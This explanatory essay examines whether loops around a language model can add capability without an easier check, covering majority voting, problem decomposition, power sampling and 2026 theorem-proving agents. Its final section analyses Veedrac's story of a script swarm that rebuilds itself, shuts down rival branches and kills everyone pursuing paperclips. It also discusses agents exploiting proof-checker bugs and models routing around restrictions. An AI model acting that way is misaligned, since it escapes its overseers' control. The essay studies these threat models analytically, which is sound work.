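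In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the two sides describe models in different starting states. If a model already produces complete solutions occasionally, reinforcement learning makes them more frequent. If it has all the necessary skills but rarely combines them, training may teach it to do so. Qu cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models first learned two functions, f and g, separately, then learned to compute f(g(x)) through reinforcement learning. If the model lacks one of the skills, it needs other training first.

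Qu's own experiments, on artificial tasks with three small models, show that the middle case is fragile. Some models could carry out every step reliably but never produced a complete solution during training, and reinforcement learning didn't improve them. After a modest number of worked examples, they succeeded occasionally and then improved substantially. Most of the evidence in this dispute comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so the balance between the three cases could differ for the largest models.

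AlphaGo Zero never faced this obstacle, even though it began with no skill. A game of Go always has a winner, so the program had successes to learn from even in its first random games. It played against itself, so the games stayed evenly matched as it improved. DeepMind also mixed random noise into the network's move probabilities to give every legal move a chance of being tried, and a Go position has at most 362 legal moves. A language model attempting a hard proof has vastly more possible answers, and it may fail ten thousand times without a reward.

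## Can a loop add capability without an easier check?

A loop can help without an easier check, contrary to what the common claim implies, because it can do more with repeated calls than choose among candidates. It can give the predictor more steps to compute with, count how often answers agree, split a problem into parts, bring in outside information, or favor text to which the predictor assigns high probability.

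### Longer reasoning

Nearly all language models are transformers, which produce each token by passing their input through a fixed number of layers. This limits how many calculations can build on one another before the token appears. Suppose someone gives a model thousands of coin flips and asks whether the number of heads is odd. To answer immediately, the model must combine all the flips within its layers, but if it can write out its work, it can note "odd" or "even" after each flip, using only the previous note and that flip.

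Each generated token goes back into the model's input, so ordinary text generation is already a simple loop. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that without intermediate steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰, which excludes the coin question for long lists. With T intermediate steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that for an input of length n, about log n steps make little difference, while a number of steps proportional to n significantly expands the problems a transformer can solve. These theorems show what a suitable model could compute, but training may not produce one.

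Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with and without reasoning before they answered. Across five benchmarks, the average share of problems that a model got right in fewer than half of its attempts was 36.9% without reasoning and 13.6% with it.

The coin example involves no check, because the model never rejects anything. Checking is harder to rule out in real reasoning. Qwen3's answers usually include phrases such as "let me check", so some of the measured gain may come from self-checking. Mistakes limit how long an unchecked chain can usefully be. Althoubi cites an experiment by Ghosal and colleagues in which forcing a model to reason past its natural stopping point lowered its accuracy.

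### Majority voting

A program can sample many answers to a question and return the most common one. Suppose a question has three possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time. The result of the vote then depends on how the other 60% is divided:

| Votes | Right answer wins if the wrong ones have 30% each | Right answer wins if the wrong ones have 50% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
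| 9 | 49% | 37% |
| 200 | 92% | 7% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | under 0.1% |

The model is equally accurate in both cases, but voting makes it almost always right in one and almost always wrong in the other. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves the general rule that, as votes accumulate, the right answer is certain to lose to any wrong answer the model gives more often. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) gives an example with nine votes drawn from a pool that includes 12 wrong responses. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if those 12 agree and 97.8% if they all differ.

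Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025), in *Best-of-∞*, estimated how accurate voting would be with unlimited samples. On 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, the accuracy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B would rise from 74.4% with one sample to 90.0%, and about 80 samples are usually enough to get close to the limit. The margin between winning and losing the vote can be narrow. Another model, Phi-4-reasoning, won the vote on one problem with 30% of its samples correct and lost on a different problem with 28% correct.

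The number of votes needed depends on the gap between the two most common answers, and further votes don't change the result once the leader is clear. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced Minerva, calculates that detecting a gap of d with 95% confidence takes at most about 4/d² samples, or 400 for a gap of 10 percentage points.

Voting can raise average accuracy while making the right answer less likely on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, took 64 votes from a small Qwen2.5 model on each of 198 difficult science questions. Average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% because a few large gains outweighed many losses, but voting hurt on 56.6% of the questions. Agreement among the samples was a poor guide to which questions would benefit. Even where the samples agreed most, the winning answer was right only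 52.5% of the time. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) found that voting helps on easy questions and hurts on hard ones, so accuracy on a mixed set can rise at first and then fall as votes are added.

Voting also leaves many correct answers unused. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) entered the larger model GPT-OSS-120B in a contest of 50 olympiad-level problems and chose each answer by a vote among up to eight attempts. The system averaged 39.3 correct answers over 21 runs. According to the contest's hosts, 20 attempts by the same model included a correct answer to about 45 of the private problems, and 100 attempts included one for about 49.

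A vote count is a score, so voting contains a verifier in the broad sense. But scoring an answer this way takes more work than producing one, because the loop has to produce dozens of other answers first. If "easier" means less work, voting is a counterexample to the claim that a loop needs an easier check to add capability. Voting still fits the claim if "easier" means more often right, since it helps only where the most common answer is right more often than a single sample.

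### Splitting a question into parts

Christiano's scheme in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* relies partly on splitting questions into parts. This can help even if nobody can check the final answer, provided the parts are easier than the whole and fit together correctly. For example, someone who can multiply single digits and add can use long multiplication to multiply numbers of any length.

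*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) tested the idea on tasks that an expert can split but can't solve directly. The model learned from answers it had assembled from its own answers to smaller questions. It learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. The paper argues that splitting a task is strictly easier than solving it without help. This gap differs from the one between checking an answer and producing it.

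Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took splitting to an extreme with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Their system used a separate call for each move and sampled until one proposed move was k votes ahead of every other. If the model proposes the right move with probability p and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the right move wins with probability

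1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

Suppose p is 0.99. Without voting, the first mistake would come after about 100 moves on average. With k = 4, the chance of a wrong move drops to about one in 100 million, so the whole solution is correct about 99% of the time. Each move takes just over four calls. The real system completed the puzzle without a mistake, using a fairly small model.

The system corrected errors here through agreement, and it also discarded responses whose form suggested a mistake, which is a crude check. The method works only if the right move is more likely than any particular wrong one. The researchers divided the task into steps themselves, and they describe finding good divisions automatically as an open problem.

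The gain ends when the parts stop getting easier or become too numerous, not at any particular number of steps. For example, a loop could factor a 1,000-digit number by testing one small range of possible factors at a time. Each range would be easy to test, but there would be far too many of them.

### Information from outside

Suppose someone picks a whole number from 1 to a million at random. No matter how long a model reasons or how many of its answers are put to a vote, its guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. But if the loop provides answers to yes-or-no questions about the number, each answer can halve the remaining possibilities, and 20 answers can identify the number without anyone having to accept or reject a proposed one.

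Looking up a person's date of birth similarly adds a fact the model lacked, although something still has to check whether the source is reliable. A lookup can even supply the whole answer, as when models in Kouremetis's cybersecurity tests found published solutions online.

Running a program usually adds exact computation but not new facts. All of Nitarach's attempts could run Python. Telling the model to start with code gave scores of 41, 38 and 34, slightly worse on average than the ordinary prompt. A program can also override a vote, and *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) recommends counting the right answers lost to overrides separately from the wrong answers corrected. A program that tests a proposed answer against the conditions of the problem is a verifier.

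Many experiments are also checks. A drug trial, for instance, tests a candidate that somebody has already proposed. But a survey of which diseases are common in a region adds information without testing a candidate. Outside information stops helping when the available sources have nothing more to add that is relevant, which can happen after one lookup or after years of measurements.

### Favoring what the model finds likely

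Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, improved a model's reasoning without training it or giving it an outside check. Their method, *power sampling*, aims to draw each complete answer with probability proportional to p^α, where p is the model's own probability for that answer and α is usually 4. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Power sampling differs from lowering the *temperature*, a common setting that sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a model can start with A, which leads to one complete answer with a probability of 40%, or with B, which leads to two complete answers with a probability of 30% each. At the temperature that corresponds to α = 4, the model starts with B 84% of the time, because B is the likelier first token. Power sampling sharpens the choice among complete answers, so the model starts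 with A 61% of the time.

Nobody can compute the exact probabilities, because that would mean adding up p^α for every possible text. Karan and Du approximate them with a loop:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program compares the probabilities of the old and new versions and tends to keep the likelier one.
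4. After ten rewrites, the model goes on to the next block.

With rewriting, a 7B Qwen model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% it reached with reinforcement learning. Lowering the temperature alone raised accuracy to 69.0%, so the rewriting added only about 6 points. It took almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, and accuracy stopped improving at about ten rewrites per block.

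Two follow-ups reduced the computing time. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports a method up to ten times as fast, and *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed.

Other work suggests the gain comes from ordinary selection. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that these methods don't come close to the intended probabilities at realistic compute budgets and mostly keep whatever is most likely. A simple substitute generated 16 answers in parallel and, every 64 tokens, copied the four most likely and dropped the rest. It scored 70.0% with another 7B Qwen model, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC. When Talwar and colleagues trained the same model to match the intended probabilities more faithfully, its answers became uselessly short, because shorter text is usually more probable.

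The benefit is also unreliable. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a 4B Qwen3 model scored 10.0% on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, with or without power sampling. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026), combining power sampling with voting gave worse results than voting alone in seven of nine settings, by up to 18.5 points. One reason is that the right answer may be reached by several moderately likely chains of reasoning. If three right chains have a probability of 20% each and one wrong chain has 40%, the right answer wins a vote with 60%. Raising each probability to the fourth power and rescaling them to sum to 100% leaves the right chains with only 16% in total.

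Power sampling therefore uses the model's own probability for the text as a check. This check takes almost no extra work, because the model computes these probabilities as it writes, so power sampling fits the common claim. The gain is limited because likely text is often wrong.

### Should the claim be restated?

A loop doesn't strictly need an easier check to add capability. Longer reasoning, splitting a problem into parts, and outside information can all add capability without a step that accepts or rejects candidate answers. Voting can too, although its score takes more work to compute than an answer takes to produce.

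The evidence better supports a narrower claim about selection, that a loop can keep gaining from it only while it can still tell good candidates from bad ones as the good ones get rarer. Voting doesn't meet this condition. If the model gives the correct answer 30% of the time, voting can at most make that answer certain, a gain of 1.7 bits however many samples the loop draws. A correct answer that appears once in a thousand samples will almost always lose the vote to a more common one, but a loop with a perfect verifier would probably find it within a few thousand samples. The narrower claim doesn't require the check to be easier, because a slow but accurate check can also support selection.

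A good defense of the original claim is that it concerns adding *optimization*, and a model that counts coin flips or looks up a birthday isn't optimizing anything. When a loop reaches an unlikely goal, there is always a check somewhere. Voting checks for agreement, and comparing two short answers is much easier than solving the problem. The million-move puzzle needed a vote at every move because errors would otherwise have accumulated. Even a model that reasons well in one long attempt probably learned to do so in training that graded its answers automatically.

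The point about errors is the strongest part of this reply, since long chains of unchecked steps tend to fail. But if agreement, likelihood and grading during past training all count as easier checks, we can no longer use the claim to tell in advance which goals a loop can't reach. A model that learned to reason on problems with answer keys can apply the same skill to problems without them. For instance, a loop planning a political campaign could collect polling data, divide the work into parts and reason about each at length. But it would gain little from generating a million plans, because it would have no reliable way to pick the best.

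## What do agents that prove theorems show?

Mathematics is the best-documented test of the generator-verifier gap, because an agent's proofs can be checked in two very different ways. When the proof is in a formal language, a program checks every step and almost never passes a wrong proof. A proof in ordinary English usually has to be checked by another model, which makes mistakes.

### A propose-and-check loop for formal proofs

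Writing formal proofs used to be slow. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labor. In 2026, AI systems began to write formal proofs routinely, building on Mathlib, a library of nearly 300,000 theorems that any new Lean proof can cite.

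Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Turing Agent*, describe a loop that turns an ordinary proof into a formal one:

1. A model translates the theorem's statement into Lean and writes definitions for any concepts the libraries lack.
2. Lean checks that the statement is valid code, and the model compares its meaning with the original. If either check fails, the model revises the statement. Once both succeed, the statement is fixed.
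3. Another model either proves the statement directly or splits it into smaller claims.
4. If it splits the statement, Lean must confirm that the smaller claims together imply the larger one.
5. Several copies of the model work on the smaller claims in parallel. They use Lean's error messages to revise their attempts, and they split claims further where necessary.
6. The program assembles the finished pieces, and Lean checks the whole proof.

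Lean acts as a step-level verifier here, because a claim that passes stays proved even if the rest of the proof fails. But the check in step 4 tests only whether the claims in the split imply the original one. Lean would accept a split that includes a false claim, since a false claim implies anything, and the loop could then use its whole budget trying to prove that claim.

Without such checks, a model would have almost no chance of getting a long proof right. The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about 17 million lines. If a model made an average of one mistake per million lines, it would get the whole proof right in about four of every 100 million attempts.

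Turing Agent proved about 83% of 248 theorems from theoretical computer science on the first attempt. It also completed formal proofs of three results that OpenAI had released without full verification. One of these proofs needed about a hundred intermediate claims.

### The results of 2026

Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, lists the year's best-known results. Most came with something a computer could check:

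| Month | Result | What confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture on how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart | Nine mathematicians verified the argument |
| July | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, using Claude, disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions | An explicit counterexample |
| August | Alpöge and two others, using Claude, found the 12 missing sizes of Hadamard matrix below 2,000 | The matrices themselves |
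| August | OpenAI's Astra model solved ten open problems | Lean proofs of all ten |
| September | OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts | About 230,000 lines of Lean |
| October | OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open problems | Lean code for about 45% |
| November | Alpöge, using Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis | About 17 million lines of Lean |
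| November | Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, with heavy use of AI, proved that Navier–Stokes solutions can break down without an outside force | About 600,000 lines of Lean |

The Jacobian and Hadamard results have the shortest certificates. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s whose rows are perpendicular to one another, so multiplying pairs of rows is enough to check it. Nobody had found one of size 668 before.

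The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to any point can differ from a standard estimate. Alpöge released his proof on November 20, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks the proof is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written.

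*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a Quanta report that finding the proof took months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance, while checking it took a day. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the work, starting in an easier mathematical setting and then moving to one that might let him combine two ideas. It also reports that he credits Claude with a key late step. The proof therefore shows what a model can achieve with an expert guide and a reliable check, but not what a loop would have found alone.

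Outsiders could not have predicted it from the model's earlier work. In August, Claude raised the share of the zeta function's zeros known to satisfy the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%, and Anthropic did not expect those techniques to lead to a full proof.

OpenAI's October release is better evidence about models working without guidance, because most of its results came from a single prompt. The company attempted about 4,000 problems and released 372 families of results. A loop fails if its generator never produces a proof, even when the check is good.

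Translating a known proof is a different task from finding a new one. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that Claude wrote a formal proof of the theorem in about eleven days. Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that the proof's 13 million lines follow a 1995 account of the original argument. People had already supplied the main ideas, and the loop filled in the details.

### Can a proof fool the checker?

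Every Lean proof has to pass the *kernel*, a small program at Lean's core. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, and that people found several in the kernel and in other proof checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent do this without being asked to, but a loop that tries enough proofs could run into a bug by accident.

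The usual protection is to run several checkers, and developers can now choose among 36. This works better than asking several language models for a verdict, because models tend to accept the same wrong answers. Programmers who write checkers separately, in different programming languages, are less likely to make the same mistake.

More checkers would not catch a flaw in Lean's logic, since they all use that logic. Breitner therefore built con-leche, a checker with a proof, based on set theory, that it can't accept a false theorem. Con-leche accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as did Lean's own kernel and several other checkers.

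Five days after the announcement, a group at Anthropic posted a version of only about 76,000 lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six checkers accepted this version too. An error in the proof is now far less likely than an error in a typical published paper.

### What the checker leaves to people

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file. People still have to choose a statement worth proving and make sure the Lean version means what they intended.

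Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is harmless, because no proof of a false statement will pass. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is worse, because a correct proof of the easier theorem will pass every check.

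The Riemann hypothesis avoided this problem because Mathlib already contained a version that experts had examined. For many other theorems, writing the formal statement alone takes a lot of work. A proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code. The AI company Axiom formally proved the classification of finite simple groups using about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions.

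Sometimes the Lean code proves less than the paper it accompanies. Buzzard counts 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the main theorem. OpenAI never said it did, but a reader told only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so.

Models also make mistakes when they translate statements into Lean. On a benchmark of 143 problems, nearly all of Turing Agent's statements were valid Lean, but only 57–62% kept the original meaning. Turing Agent locks the main statement before trying to prove it, because a model that could change the statement during a difficult proof might gradually turn it into an easier theorem. Even with a perfect proof checker, the loop therefore depends on a fallible judgment about whether the Lean statement matches the original.

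### When another model is the referee

Agents that work in ordinary English can rely only on fallible judgments. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which Liu also discusses, uses a Gemini model to generate a proof, check it and revise it. In a study of 700 open problems posed by Erdős, it solved four autonomously. It also attempted First Proof, a set of ten lemmas that eleven mathematicians took from their own unpublished research. A majority of assessors accepted six of its proofs. Experts judged about five of an OpenAI model's proofs for the same lemmas to be correct.

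Loops can thus solve some research problems without a mechanical check. But human experts judged which proofs were correct, so these results don't show that Aletheia could have identified them by itself.

*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Rethlas. Its generator writes a draft of lemmas and their proofs, and keeps notes on what has failed. Its verifier starts afresh each time and sees only the draft and the references, so the reasoning that misled the generator can't mislead the verifier. The verifier lists errors and gaps, and the two repeat the cycle until the list is empty.

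Rethlas solved a problem in commutative algebra that D. D. Anderson had posed in 2014. A companion agent, Archon, translated the proof into Lean and had to fill some nontrivial gaps. The verifier was right that the argument worked, but it had accepted a proof with missing steps.

A rule meant to make checking stricter led the agent Rethlas to choose a worse citation. Rethlas has to quote in full any theorem it cites. In a proof about algebraic groups, the theorem it needed was in a copyrighted book, so it cited a survey instead, but the survey's version left out the part the proof required. The mistake was easy to repair because the theorem in the book was correct.

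### Why one loop was not enough

Rethlas tries one approach at a time. It keeps everything in a single draft, which two agents can't safely edit at once, and its generator rereads the whole draft in every round. These limits matter for problems that need many lemmas. On one problem about matroids, which are abstract models of independence, Rethlas's verifier rejected every draft from three runs.

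*Danus* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works more like a research group. A main agent chooses directions and assigns tasks to several workers. Each worker proposes one small statement with a proof, and a fresh verifier judges it. Accepted statements enter a shared graph of facts that records which ones each proof uses. The main agent can't add facts itself, so it can't bypass the verifier to finish sooner.

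Danus solved the matroid problem in about five days with seven workers. The verifier accepted 3,157 facts, of which the main theorem needed 499. The workers had to explore widely because nobody could tell in advance which lemmas would be useful.

With this many facts, even a low error rate is a problem. If one accepted fact in a thousand is wrong and the errors are independent, there is a 39% chance that at least one of the 499 is wrong. At one in a hundred, the chance is over 99%. Workers may also use a false lemma more often than a true one, because they look for facts that make their own tasks easier, and a false lemma can make a hard theorem look easy.

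The July Danus paper reports almost no false passes. In the November notes, Shurui Liu, a co-author of the paper, lists occasional false passes among the system's limitations and warns that with a weak verifier, false lemmas pile up "like a denial-of-service attack" once generation is scaled up. The two accounts are compatible if errors are rare per fact but appear in large runs. Danus can delete a false fact and everything that depends on it, but only after somebody has noticed the error.

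A paper can also be wrong even if every fact it uses is correct. When Danus writes up a proof, it shortens arguments and joins facts whose statements don't quite match, so the verifier has to check the finished manuscript as well.

Pharos, the successor to Danus, gives stronger models larger tasks. Its workers spend one or two hours on a fact instead of about ten minutes, and the main agent records which approaches look promising. Using GPT-6 Astra, Pharos found a new algebraic proof of a known theorem, the Hartshorne conjecture, in just under 20 hours without human help. Three mathematicians had tried the same problem with GPT-6 Astra Pro in its chat interface and failed, despite many rounds of guidance. The final proof used four of the 273 facts that Pharos accepted.

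### Selected cases or fair tests?

These comparisons are selected case studies, not controlled trials. The people who built the systems reported the successes, and Liu doesn't say how many problems the systems failed to solve. The notes describe their material as biased and the evaluation of such agents as "still largely empirical".

The systems also used very different amounts of computation. On the matroid problem, Danus ran seven workers for about 50 active hours, which is far more computation than a chat session or a typical run of Rethlas uses. Danus may have succeeded because of its shared graph, the extra computation, or both. Running Rethlas many times independently, with the same total computation, would help separate these explanations.

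One strength of the matroid case is that Danus could not have looked up the solution, because the mathematician who had already solved the problem held back his paper. First Proof is better evidence about agents in general, because outsiders chose the problems in advance and experts judged the answers. However, it has only ten problems.

### Finding errors and confirming them

Paul Christiano argued that a hidden flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, a system for checking proofs that is built around the same idea. A model called the proposer divides the proof into pieces, examines the whole proof and each piece, and lists possible errors. Another model, the validator, judges each possible error 16 times, each time deciding whether it is imaginary, minor or serious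 enough to break the proof. OSVerify rejects the proof if the share of "serious" verdicts on any single error reaches a set threshold.

In one experiment, the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 68% on a measure of how well it separated good cases from bad when it judged whole proofs, and 90% when it judged specific errors. Guessing would score 50%. This supports Christiano's argument, at least for errors that a model can find.

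Nie and colleagues then measured how many wrong proofs each method caught if it could reject at most 5% of valid ones:

| Method | Putnam100 (competition problems) | Hard2Verify (competition problems) | FirstProof-Eval (research problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgment | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Vote among 16 judgments | 38% | 69% | 36% |
| OSVerify | 70% | 85% | 58% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 90% | 83% | 62% |

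A single judge rejected more than 5% of valid proofs, so the only way to stay within the limit was to accept everything. The zeros result from that limit and don't show that the judge never spots an error.

OSVerify was clearly better than voting, and on the research problems it remained better when both used the same number of tokens. But it passed 42% of the wrong research proofs, so a pass only slightly more than doubles the odds that a proof is right. Nie and colleagues deliberately used weak models to imitate problems beyond a model's ability, and stronger models should do better. However, they chose the rejection thresholds using the same proofs they reported on, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic. The sets are also small, with 50 valid proofs and 58 wrong ones in Putnam100.

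OSVerify's validator can only confirm errors that its proposer suggests. Training the validator didn't improve results on Hard2Verify because the untrained validator already confirmed nearly every serious error the proposer found.

Stronger models have made OSVerify useful in real research. It found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed, and experts confirmed them, though the main conclusions still held. It also found an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, an old problem in number theory, after twelve rounds of review by other AI systems had found none. These cases show that OSVerify can catch errors other reviewers miss, but they don't measure how many it misses.

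Stricter refereeing can catch more wrong proofs but fail to verify valid ones. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) tested models on 21 proofs of First Proof problems. A model that judged each proof as a whole caught eight of the 10 wrong ones. The two it missed made false claims in a rigorous style about topics the model had limited knowledge of. A method that made the model spell out every step caught all 10, but it failed to verify three of the 11 valid proofs. In one case, the model did not accept an assumption that specialists in the field take for granted.

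### Checking as the bottleneck

When models produce proofs faster than people can read them, the referee's error rate determines how much work is left for experts. Suppose one candidate proof in a hundred is valid. Without a filter, experts would read an average of 100 proofs for each valid one. At the error rates on the research problems, voting would reduce that to about 68 and OSVerify to about 45.

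A formal proof saves experts from checking the argument line by line, but compiling it can take a lot of memory. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI has withdrawn three of its October manuscripts because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.

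A Lean certificate also doesn't explain why a theorem is true. Rubinstein is writing a guide to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the help of several AI models. The November 22 draft is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen assumptions that it doesn't prove outright. A loop can use a theorem as soon as the checker accepts it, but mathematicians who want to build on the ideas have to wait until someone works them out.

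Few fields outside mathematics have a verifier as reliable as Lean, which may limit how far these results carry over. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Testing such an improvement may take a long training run instead of a day of proof checking.

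## For which goals can a wrapped predictor become a strong optimizer?

Few goals outside mathematics have a checker like Lean, so a loop needs another way to test whether an idea worked. A short story about paperclips illustrates how important that test is.

### The paperclip script

Veedrac (2022), in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, imagines a developer who has built a very capable text predictor and has six reasons for thinking it is safe:

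- It has no wants, because nothing in its training rewarded it for gathering resources.
- It doesn't plan, because it has no memory and can think for the equivalent of only about ten seconds at a time.
- Its ideas are never too advanced for people to check, because it can't accumulate new knowledge from one use to the next.
- It has no stake in the real world and handles fact and fiction alike.
- It lacks many details that a disastrous plan would need, such as the layout of a particular factory.
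- It works through a pile of special-purpose tricks and is not a fully general reasoner.

The developer asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. Asked for a better way, it writes a script that does roughly this:

```
ideas = model("list ideas for getting the most paperclips by tomorrow")
for each idea in ideas:
    program = model("write code that carries out this idea: " + idea)
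    run program
```

The developer reads the script and decides not to run it. Veedrac then describes what might have happened if it had been run. The script might have crashed or placed a great many orders. Or the output of one call to the model might have pointed out that the parts of the script were poorly coordinated and included a remedy. In that scenario, later calls rebuild the script, spread across a cluster of computers and multiply. One branch starts to save its results in a database, determines that it is better organized than the others, and shuts them down. The swarm then pursues paperclips ruthlessly, and everyone dies.

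The model in the story doesn't need to want paperclips. Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from strong optimization, and that an agent is only a convenient tool for applying it. The agent part can be a few badly written scripts. In the comments, Veedrac adds that being an agent isn't enough to make something dangerous, since a dog is an agent too.

### What tells the loop that an idea worked?

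The original script has a generator but no verifier. It runs every program without counting paperclips or comparing ideas. It might still do better than a single answer by taking more actions, since ten orders from ten shops bring more paperclips than one, but none of that gain comes from selecting better actions.

The script doesn't even check that its own steps make sense. The version in the story has a misspelled variable, so each request for code would leave out the idea. A Unix shell normally treats an unknown variable as blank and reports no error, so the script would keep running.

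The swarm, by contrast, "evolves and selects", Veedrac writes, which requires some kind of score. The story mentions crashes, duplicated work and poor coordination. A program can detect all of these within seconds, so a loop could plausibly become good at fixing them. But the paperclips don't arrive until the next day, and until then the best sign of success is an order confirmation. That would help the swarm find the cheapest shop with the fastest delivery, but not choose between two designs for a paperclip factory.

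Veedrac answers that the model can estimate whether a plan would work without trying it. The predictor is then its own verifier, so it has the same weaknesses as self-checking in other settings. If the model has a misconception about factories, every copy in the swarm shares it. Veedrac also acknowledges that nothing trained the model to give answers so much better than the text it learned from. The catastrophe therefore requires a predictor that is already very good at judging unfamiliar plans, and the loop contributes less than it first appears to.

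One commenter objected that people have to think while they carry out a plan, not only while they write it. Veedrac replied that the system in the story chooses its actions one at a time, in response to what it has observed. That defends the story's structure but makes the speed of feedback more important. A swarm can observe the result of rewriting its own code immediately, but it might wait months to learn that it built a factory on the wrong site.

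Later in the essay, the developer tries restricting the model. If it may not call itself, it suggests calling a different model. If it may only advise people on a new factory, it helps them invent self-replicating nanotechnology. Calling a different model takes one line of code, and anyone can test it immediately. Inventing the nanotechnology would take a long series of laboratory experiments, and the story doesn't explain how anyone learned which designs worked.

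The software half of the story has held up well. Coding agents now routinely write programs, run them and fix their own errors, and few users read every script before it runs. One commenter had predicted that somebody would build a tool to run such code at the press of a button.

### Which tasks give a loop something to select on?

Veedrac's story moves between tasks that are very different to check. Wei lists five properties that make it easier to train AI on a task:

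1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The check has little noise, meaning that its result closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. The check gives a graded score, so it can rank solutions as well as accept or reject them.

One problem that has all five properties is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a given size. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years. He also points out that people can improve a task's properties by preparing for it. Reading code to see whether it works is tedious, but someone who has written good tests can check any number of programs quickly. Preparation helps less with a proposal such as "eat only bison and broccoli", which takes a second to suggest but years to test for whether it is good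 for people.

Wei's list concerns training, where a wrong answer usually wastes only compute. For a loop that acts in the world, it also matters how soon the outcome is known, how many tries the loop gets, how much harm a failed try does, and whether anyone can undo that harm.

The first two determine how much selection is possible. If each try takes time d, the loop can run m tries at once, and the whole effort lasts for time T, then the number of tries is

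N = m × T / d

Choosing among N finished results adds at most log₂ N bits of selection. A thousand computers running one-second tests for a day can try 86 million programs, which allows up to 26 bits. A government that can try only one five-year plan gets no selection from its result.

Failed tries matter most when they can end the whole effort, for example because the money runs out or somebody notices and intervenes. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and each failure ends the effort with probability h. Then

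P(success before the effort ends) = p / (p + (1 − p) × h)

If p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is 1% and failures are harmless, a loop that keeps trying will eventually succeed. If 5% of failures end the effort, its chance of success falls to 17%. If 50% do, the chance is 2%, only slightly better than the 1% from a single try.

The table gives rough values for six kinds of goal.

| Goal | When the outcome shows | Number of tries | A failed try |
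|---|---|---|---|
| Software with tests | Seconds to hours | Thousands or more | Wastes some compute |
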